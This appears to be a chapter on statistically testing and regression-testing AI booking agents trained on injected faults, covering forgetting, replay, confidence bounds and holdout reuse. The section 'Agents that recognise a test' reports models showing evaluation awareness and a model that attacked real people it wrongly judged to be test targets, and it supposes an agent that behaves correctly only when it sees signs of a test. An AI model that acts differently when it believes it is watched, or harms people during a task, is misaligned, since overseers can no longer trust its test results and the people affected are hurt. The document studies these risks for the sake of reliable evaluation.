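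Dong and colleagues' results do not isolate the benefit of wide coverage. On one set of customer-service tasks, Agent-Reflex raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 14.1 to 38.4 when tools were faulty. It raised the score even more without faults, from 26.2 to 62.1, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the tasks. Their main ablation does not test coverage either, because it removes other parts of the method and keeps the mix of faults the same.

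A developer with eight families of faults could train the agent on six and keep two for testing. Holding back a few messages from every family instead would keep more variety in training, but the test would then check new wordings of familiar faults. Holding back whole families is a harder test of whether the agent can handle an unfamiliar fault, though two families are still a small sample of what can go wrong with a real airline's service.

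## Regression tests when the system keeps learning

Suppose an airline issues Bob's ticket but its reply gets lost, so the hand-written booking client resends the request and buys him a second ticket. An engineer writes a test that drops the reply at that point and counts Bob's tickets, and the test fails. The engineer then makes the client look up the itinerary before resending, and the test passes. The test now runs automatically after every change to the client, as a regression test. A regression is the return of a fixed failure, or the loss of something that used to work, after a change. The repair lasts until someone changes the code it depends on, and if that change breaks it, the test fails the same day.

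One cheap run can tell an engineer this much because of three assumptions:

1. Runs are repeatable. The same code given the same fault behaves the same way, so a test that starts failing means that something changed.
2. Changes are mostly local. An edit to the seat-map code rarely affects how the client handles a lost reply.
3. The check is not itself the target. The engineer repairs the cause, and the test only reports whether the repair worked.

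Ordinary software does not fully meet these assumptions either. Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flaky tests. Edits can also affect distant parts of a program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models extend programs through long chains of requests. For every model, the most common kind of first failure was breaking behaviour that the request had not asked it to change. Tests that had passed before the request caught 1,251 of these 1,329 regressions, although the study could count only regressions that some test exposed. Tests are less reliable when a program is optimised to pass them, as GenProg's patch to the median program showed.

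A learner departs much further from all three assumptions.

### One pass or one failure settles little

The same agent can handle a lost reply on one attempt and buy a second ticket on the next. Always choosing the most probable next word does not fully prevent this, because the output can still vary with how the server groups requests, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out. A developer who controls all the randomness can reproduce a failure exactly, which helps with debugging. But after an update, that run is only one of many the new policy could produce.

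The developer therefore has to ask whether the success rate has fallen. Suppose the old version handles the lost reply in 90% of attempts and the new one in 80%. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. This gives

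n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 runs per version. With only ten runs each, the worse version would score at least as well as the better one 38% of the time.

Bhardwaj's estimate is about 100 runs for a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. The formula for comparing one version with a fixed standard gives the same number if the developer treats the old version's 90% pass rate as exactly known and looks only for a fall. Treating the old rate as known is reasonable when the old version has already had many runs. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 runs per version. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds the same pattern for whole benchmarks, where detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement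 takes 36.

A complete collapse can be detected in a few runs, but a gradual decline takes many more. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four runs in a row, so four straight failures are strong evidence that something broke.

The usual rule that every test must pass is also too strict for a whole suite. If a developer keeps 50 past failures as tests and the agent handles each one 95% of the time, it will pass all 50 in a single run only 8% of the time. The rule would therefore block almost every version, including those with nothing wrong. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive," to pass and fail for when there are too few runs to tell.

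He also estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, or 5,000 runs per check, would cost $25,000–75,000 if a complex run costs $5–15. His own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, about three cents each, so the price depends heavily on the task and the model. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78%.

### An update can undo unrelated behaviour

The second assumption fails because one set of weights handles every request. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied the consequences in image classifiers. It defines a negative flip as an example that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Its training method gives extra weight to the examples that the old model classified correctly, so that the new model makes fewer errors overall and fewer negative flips.

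Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured such flips in language models. They define the negative flip rate as

NFR = the probability that the new model is wrong, given that the old model was right.

In a comparison of five pairs of successive open models with seven to nine billion weights, every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 20 points. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each update lost between 10 and 17 of those. These releases changed far more than a round of reinforcement learning would, so the comparison shows only that average accuracy can rise while a model fails many problems it used to solve. Returning to the old version can also lose correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models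 that judged how relevant documents were to searches. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8%.

Negative flips are harder to count in an agent that behaves differently from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at every task, and a developer runs each task once before and once after an update that did nothing. Of the tasks that passed the first time, 10% will fail the second. The developer has to subtract these apparent flips from the count or measure each task's success rate.

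Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning makes a model forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on those benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas training on example answers produced similar gains but weakened old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the new policy had moved from the old one on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in four models with up to eight billion weights. They attribute it to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current outputs as training data.

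In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on five image-reasoning tasks, one after another. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% when they tested each task immediately after training on it, and 48.5% when they tested all five at the end. With GSPO, a later algorithm, the average fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped too. Penalizing the model for moving away from its old policy, as measured on the current task's data, did not reliably help. They argue that such a penalty protects old tasks only if they resemble the new one.

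These results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of skill. The first two trained a model on one new task and checked abilities it already had, many of them from its original training on huge amounts of text. Luo and colleagues checked recently acquired skills after several more rounds of training. If an agent learns from injected faults how to recover from a lost reply, that ability is more like the recently acquired skills. This is an inference, since none of the three studies measured recovery from faults.

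Forgetting also occurs within a single run on a fixed set of tasks. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the best success rate that a model ever reached on each test problem and compared it with the rates at the start and end of training. The average gain splits into two parts:

net gain = (best rate − starting rate) − (best rate − final rate).

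A model with eight billion weights, trained on mathematics, gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5. The losses offset more than half of the gains, but the average score still rose by 10.7 points, so a developer watching only the average would have missed them.

### Replaying old failures

Continuing to train on old cases works well against forgetting. When Shen and colleagues stored the model's earlier correct solutions and mixed them into later updates, the loss from forgetting fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

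Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, explain why a solved task needs this protection. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, the task no longer contributes to the updates, but other tasks still change the weights it relies on. Their method periodically gives the model some of its solved tasks again. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (about 21%), the model failed at least one attempt. That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, since a model with a steady success rate of 97% would make at least one mistake in eight attempts about 22% of the time. A controlled comparison is more convincing. The model did worse on solved tasks when the review was delayed by 5 to 40 training steps than when it was immediate, and the gap grew with the delay. The reviews used about 2% of the training prompts and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to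 64.1%.

But replay breaks the third assumption. If Bob's agent trains repeatedly on the lost reply, training directly raises its success rate on that case. A pass then shows that the agent has learned the case, but not that it has stopped buying second tickets whenever a reply goes missing. Replay can also hide a regression, because the agent may gradually lose the general habit of checking before it resends while practice keeps its score on the replayed case at 95%.

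A test may also pass for reasons unrelated to the repair. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a check for this in coding agents whose fixes are written rules or small programs. The author replays five past failures with and without their fixes, and repeats two of them on older models to see whether newer models would have avoided the failure anyway. Removing a written rule takes a minute, but nobody can cleanly remove one lesson from a model's weights, so the equivalent test for a trained agent is a second training run without that failure.

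### Repairing a failure without learning from it

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between how well agents handle an old failure and how well they handle new tasks. The agents learn by changing something outside the model: a memory of lessons, a document describing a skill, or the guidance that the surrounding program adds to the prompt. The study used ten models and four environments, covering household tasks in a text game, customer service, web navigation and online shopping.

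For each model, the researchers collected tasks that it had failed on all three attempts. The agent worked through these tasks, and only its failures could trigger changes to its memory, skill or guidance. It did not see the correct answers or any scores. After each change, it retried the tasks that had prompted the change. The researchers also tested it at intervals on a fixed set of other tasks, set aside before the learning began.

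The agents recovered some of the failed tasks but rarely made lasting gains on unseen ones. On the web-navigation sites, they recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failures, and most ended at or below their starting score on the unseen tasks. On one site, a model recovered 11.1% of its failures while its score on unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That fall is only two tasks out of 27, well within the noise, so the evidence is the pattern across many models and environments. Exceptions included a shopping agent whose average score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100. Extending the household tasks to 800 did not produce lasting gains. Some of the recoveries may also be luck, because an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will often fail four times in a row and then succeed.

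Many of the lessons were wrong. One agent had to find a statue and look at it under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a success and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another. Human reviewers found that the agent had blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 53% of such updates, depending on the model and environment.

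Wrong lessons explained only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in five settings, keeping only lessons that people had verified as correct. Recovery of the original failures improved modestly in all five, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no better than without lessons. The correct lessons remained tied to the steps and conditions of the task they came from.

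Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more than learning from failures. Telling the agent its score, or letting it explore further after a failure, helped only a little. A successful attempt gives the agent a complete working procedure, which it would still have to work out after a failure. But the successful attempts came from tasks that the model could already do reliably, so the two sets of attempts differed in their tasks as well as their outcomes.

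The models' weights stayed frozen throughout, which limits what these results imply for reinforcement learning. A model has to find a lesson in its prompt, read it and apply it to the new case, while a weight update changes the policy directly. As the key-and-hammer game showed, such an update can spread a habit to cases where the model never practised it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks that arrive in stages, and found that prompt-based methods fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts, though noisy rewards disrupted it. Zhao and colleagues' main experiment also has no close equivalent in GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail equally. One of their findings does carry over, which is that success on a retried failure is a poor measure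 of success elsewhere, so a developer has to measure both.

### One copy for training, other variants for checking

A developer can turn each failure into several versions with the same cause. One version goes into training, where replay keeps the system from forgetting it, and the developer uses the others only for checking. It is best to divide the versions before training starts, as Zhao and colleagues did with their tasks, so that nobody can choose the checking versions to suit the result.

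For the double booking, the training copy could be the original case, in which the airline issues Bob's ticket and the confirmation call then times out. In one checking variant, a hotel's reply breaks off halfway. In another, a payment goes through but the service returns a server error. In all three cases, the agent should find out whether the first request worked before sending another. Changing only Bob's name would mostly test whether the agent remembers the original, while having the airline cancel the flight would test a different skill.

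With both scores, testers can distinguish problems that would look the same in a single regression test. If the agent handles the training copy but not the variants, it has learned that case without the general habit. If it used to handle both and now fails both, it has probably forgotten the habit, and more practice may restore it. If it has become worse only on the variants, replay is preserving its handling of the old case but not of similar ones.

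Reserving variants for checking has considerable drawbacks. The agent gets no practice on them, though they might have been the most useful examples to train on. Someone also has to write them and confirm that they share the cause of the original failure. A program can do this for puzzles. Shen and colleagues generated 22,000 puzzles of one kind for training and another 500 for testing. Faults in a booking service take more work, and a generator that always builds them the same way would give the training and checking versions the same accidental features.

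Testing each of 50 past failures 200 times would take 10,000 runs for every version of the agent. The developer could instead spread 200 runs over all 50, four for each. That would detect a 10-point fall in the average pass rate, and a case the agent now always fails would show up as four straight failures. But it would usually miss a fall from 90% to 80% in a single case.

A developer who trains the agent on a checking variant it failed, or repeatedly uses a variant's results to choose between versions, also has to write a new variant, because the old one is no longer a reliable check.

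## How much confidence a passed fault test gives

According to *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the harder it is to disrupt a system's steady state, the more confidence engineers can have in the system. The principle doesn't quantify that confidence, but it is easy to calculate for a system that stays fixed.

### What 300 passes are worth

Suppose a system mishandles a fraction p of the faults it meets. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures can rule out every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the limit

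p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system mishandles at most 1% of faults. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The 95% means that a system that mishandles more than 1% of faults has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of mishandling 1% or less. If all of a team's agents mishandle 2% of faults, one of them will occasionally get a perfect score even though it still mishandles 2%.

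The limit also applies only to cases where a fault has occurred. If 2% of bookings meet a fault and the agent mishandles at most 1% of those, it mishandles at most one booking in 5,000 because of faults.

The calculation depends on three conditions:

1. The system stays the same during the test and afterwards.
2. The faults are independent draws from the fault distribution in deployment.
3. The test did not shape the system. Nobody trained it on these faults, adjusted it after seeing the results, or chose it for its score.

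The second condition is easy to break without noticing. If Bob's agent passes 300 timeouts but a fifth of real faults are wrong prices, the agent could mishandle every wrong price and fail on at least 20% of real faults. Repeated runs can also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the 300 runs cover 30 faults ten times each, and the agent treats a given fault the same way every time, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 10%.

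Chaos experiments rarely meet this condition. At Netflix, a program called Monocle generates many of the experiments that ChAP runs. Basiri and colleagues explain that it prioritizes experiments most likely to expose a weakness, especially in heavily used parts of the system, and leaves out those its rules mark as unsafe, such as blocking a call that has no fallback. The prioritizing makes failures more common than in normal operation and the exclusions make them rarer, so a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of passed experiments. A pass still shows that a particular fallback worked against a particular fault.

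Even when all three conditions hold, testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Aircraft software may need a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in the same year that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. Likewise, if every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before a system passed 300 tests, the chance that it also passes the next 300 is 301/601, or about 50%.

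A booking agent does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but showing that it fails on at most one fault in 10,000 would still take 30,000 passed tests.

### Choosing the checkpoint that passed

A developer can break the third condition without any further training. Suppose the developer has saved 50 checkpoints, each of which mishandles 1% of faults, and runs 300 faults on every one. A given checkpoint passes all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the checkpoints' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

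1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A system this weak should pass the test about one time in twenty, but it passes more than nine times in ten because the developer can pick whichever checkpoint passed.

To correct for choosing among N candidates, the tester can require that the chance of any bad candidate passing stays below 5%. That chance is at most N(1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

p ≈ (3 + ln N)/n.

For 50 candidates, 300 passes support a limit of 2.3%, and a limit of 1% takes about 690 passes. Choosing a candidate first and then testing it on new faults takes fewer runs. Running 690 faults on each of 50 checkpoints takes 34,500 runs, while running 300 on each and then testing the winner on 300 new faults takes 15,300. The plain 3/n rule then applies to the second test.

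The correction grows only with the logarithm of N, so even with a million candidates, 300 passes would support a limit of 5.6%. But the developer must list the candidates before the test, and gradient training has no such list. Each update uses the outcomes of the latest attempts to produce the next policy, so the candidates are all the policies that training could have reached.

Nobody knows how many that is. A model with four billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the formula would require more than four trillion passes for a limit of 1%. That number is far too high, because training from one starting model can reach only a tiny fraction of those settings, but there is no accepted way to count the ones it can reach.

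Training also makes better use of its results than a developer who picks the best-scoring checkpoint. The developer gets one score per checkpoint and can only accept or reject each one whole, while the training algorithm adjusts the policy after every batch of attempts and can combine habits that helped with different faults. This helps improve the agent, but it means that a perfect record on the training faults gives much less confidence than the same record on new ones.

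### Looking at the same faults again

A developer can fit an agent to held-out faults without training on them, by repeatedly testing it and changing the prompt or the reward. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that the usual error bounds for testing many candidates fail when each new candidate depends on earlier scores from the same data.

The damage can build up from small choices. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this in a simulation. The researchers generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as a holdout set for checking. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, took the 500 with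 the strongest correlations in the training half, and used their votes to predict the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50%. Each of the 500 attributes happened to correlate slightly with the right answers in that set, and the vote combined these chance correlations. A developer who tries hundreds of small changes to an agent and keeps those that help on the held-out faults risks overestimating the agent's performance in the same way.

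Dwork and colleagues also explain why it helps to limit what the developer learns from each look. If the answers so far amount to k bits of information, at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers were possible. A developer who follows a given strategy could therefore have ended up with at most 2ᵏ different agents. Putting N = 2ᵏ into the correction for N candidates gives

p ≈ (3 + 0.69k)/n.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent on the same 300 faults and learns only whether each version passed all of them. Those answers carry ten bits of information, so if the final version passes, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3.3% instead of 1%. If the developer learns the exact number of passes each time, the answers can carry 82 bits, and the limit rises to 20%. Reading the transcripts of failed attempts reveals far more. These limits hold even for a developer who is trying to game the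 test, so ordinary use will often weaken the result less.

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For a fault test, it would compare the agent's success rate on the faults used in development with its rate on the held-out faults. If the two rates are close, it returns the development rate, so the developer learns little about the held-out faults. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out rate with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

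With Thresholdout, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set. But that set had 10,000 examples, and the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires. Under the proof's settings, guaranteeing that ten answers are accurate to within 10 percentage points would take about a million held-out faults. A developer with a few hundred faults is better off checking the holdout set less often and getting only pass-or-fail answers.

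Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is designed for competitions where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It shows an entrant a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 80%, an entry that scores 80.6% is still shown as 80%, while one that scores 81.3% is shown as 81%. Entrants therefore don't see small chance fluctuations and can't use them to build up a higher score.

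Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder by attacking a simulated leaderboard with random guesses. They submitted many random sets of answers, kept those that were more than half right, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard based on 4,000 answers, the combined entry appeared far better than chance, though it was no better than guessing on answers outside the leaderboard. Under the Ladder, the error stayed small. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

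### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

In practice, researchers have reused some test sets for years with little sign of this kind of overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

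Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against the old images for longest. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best recent model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. On both benchmarks the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

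Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how many human reviewers had to agree that an image showed the object. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

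Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test set during a competition, and their scores on a separate, unused part determine the winner. In most competitions the split is random, so the two parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point. The largest competition scored by accuracy had over 35,000 submissions.

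The exceptions are relevant to fault tests. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from seven people. The largest gap was in a competition whose two parts were not random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and think that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

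Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that models are too alike for selection to achieve much. If a hundred models fail on mostly the same images, choosing the best of them is much less of a search than choosing among a hundred independent models.

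### Whether this extends to faults

Similarity should help with checkpoints too. Fifty checkpoints from one training run behave mostly alike, so the 92% in the earlier example is too high for them. If they all behaved identically, the chance of a pass would be 4.9%, as for a single checkpoint. The real chance is somewhere between these figures, so using a large set of held-out faults to pick one checkpoint is probably less dangerous than the worst-case formulas suggest.

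The evidence is much weaker for small test sets. A developer may have a few hundred held-out faults from a handful of families, which is closer to the seven people than to the 10,000 examples. Agent development also has clear cases of overfitting. For example, the AgentSWE builders' gains on the visible cases barely carried over to held-out cases from the same pool.

The evidence from the image benchmarks and Kaggle does not apply to faults used in training, so it gives no reason to treat an agent's success on those faults as a test result. In those cases, people used test scores to choose and adjust models, but the models learned from separate training data. An agent trained on injected faults learns directly from the faults themselves.

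An injector that draws a new fault for every attempt avoids part of the problem, because each attempt is a new test of the current policy. Its results can show how well the agent handles that injector's faults, but not how well it handles real ones, and the difference may be large. Changing only how many reviewers had to agree moved ImageNet scores by 14 points. A developer who keeps only logged outages with a clear error message could change an agent's apparent reliability at least as much.

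### Agents that recognise a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for the hand-written booking client, which runs the same code for an injected timeout as for a real one. But an agent responds to everything in its history, which can contain signs of a test, such as a passenger who is always called Bob or a service that always recovers on the third call. An agent that looks up the itinerary only when it sees such signs could pass any number of tests and still buy duplicate tickets for real customers.

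Some recent models notice tests. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be among the most situationally aware of its recent models. Noticing a test matters here only if it changes what the model does. The post cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Such changes may also become harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports pre-deployment tests indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

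A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. In a fault test, a second ticket therefore counts as a failure even if the agent wrote that the airline was probably simulated.

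### A test on sealed faults

A developer can meet most of the conditions by keeping a set of faults out of training and hidden from the people who adjust the agent.

1. Freeze the agent, including its prompt, its memory and the program around it.
2. Run it on sealed faults, drawn as far as possible in the proportions found in records of real outages. Run the same tasks without faults as clean controls.
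3. Limit the looks. Decide beforehand how many runs to make, what counts as a failure and how often anyone may use the set, and report only whether the agent passed.
4. If it passes, inject a few faults in production, on a small share of customers.
5. Repeat the test after every update.

As in ChAP, controls separate the effect of the fault from everything else. An agent that completes 95% of bookings without faults has almost no chance of completing 300 in a row with faults, so the 3/n rule is more useful for rare and serious failures, such as buying a second ticket or telling Bob that he has a ticket when he does not. The controls also show whether the agent avoids these failures only by refusing to book anything.

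For ordinary completion, the tester compares the rates for clean and faulty bookings. If the agent completes 95% of clean bookings and 91% of faulty ones, faults seem to lower the completion rate by 4 points. But with 300 runs of each, the margin of error on that difference is also about 4 points, so a reliable estimate needs more runs.

Passing a test on whole new families of sealed faults gives more confidence than passing one on new wordings of familiar faults, which is easier. The tester should also record whether each fault actually occurred and, as in SSCBench, whether the agent saw evidence of it before acting.

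If the agent fails, the developer will want to know why, but after someone reads the transcripts, the sealed set can no longer serve as an unseen test. It is better to look for the cause with a separate collection of development faults. If those faults don't reveal the cause, the developer can open the sealed set, learn from it and replace it.

Production experiments reduce the risk that the agent recognises a test, because the requests come from real customers. Experiments on a booking agent need tighter limits than Netflix's video experiments, since stopping an experiment does not undo a purchase. A developer could start with refundable tickets and have a person approve each retry. Small experiments can also miss failures that affect few people. Basiri and colleagues warn that if a problem occurs only on one uncommon brand of television, the total number of video starts will barely change.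 The agent could similarly fail with one small airline without visibly changing the overall completion rate, so the tester should check small groups separately.

Repeating the test after every update takes many faults and runs, because the old version's passes set no limit for the new one. Testing 20 successive versions on 300 new faults each would take 6,000 sealed faults and 6,000 runs. The developer could instead reuse one set and reveal only whether each version passed. By the formula for k bits, keeping the limit at 1% for all 20 versions would then take only about 1,700 faults, but 34,000 runs. Reuse therefore makes sense when realistic faults are hard to collect but easy to run, and new faults are better when each run takes a lot of resources.
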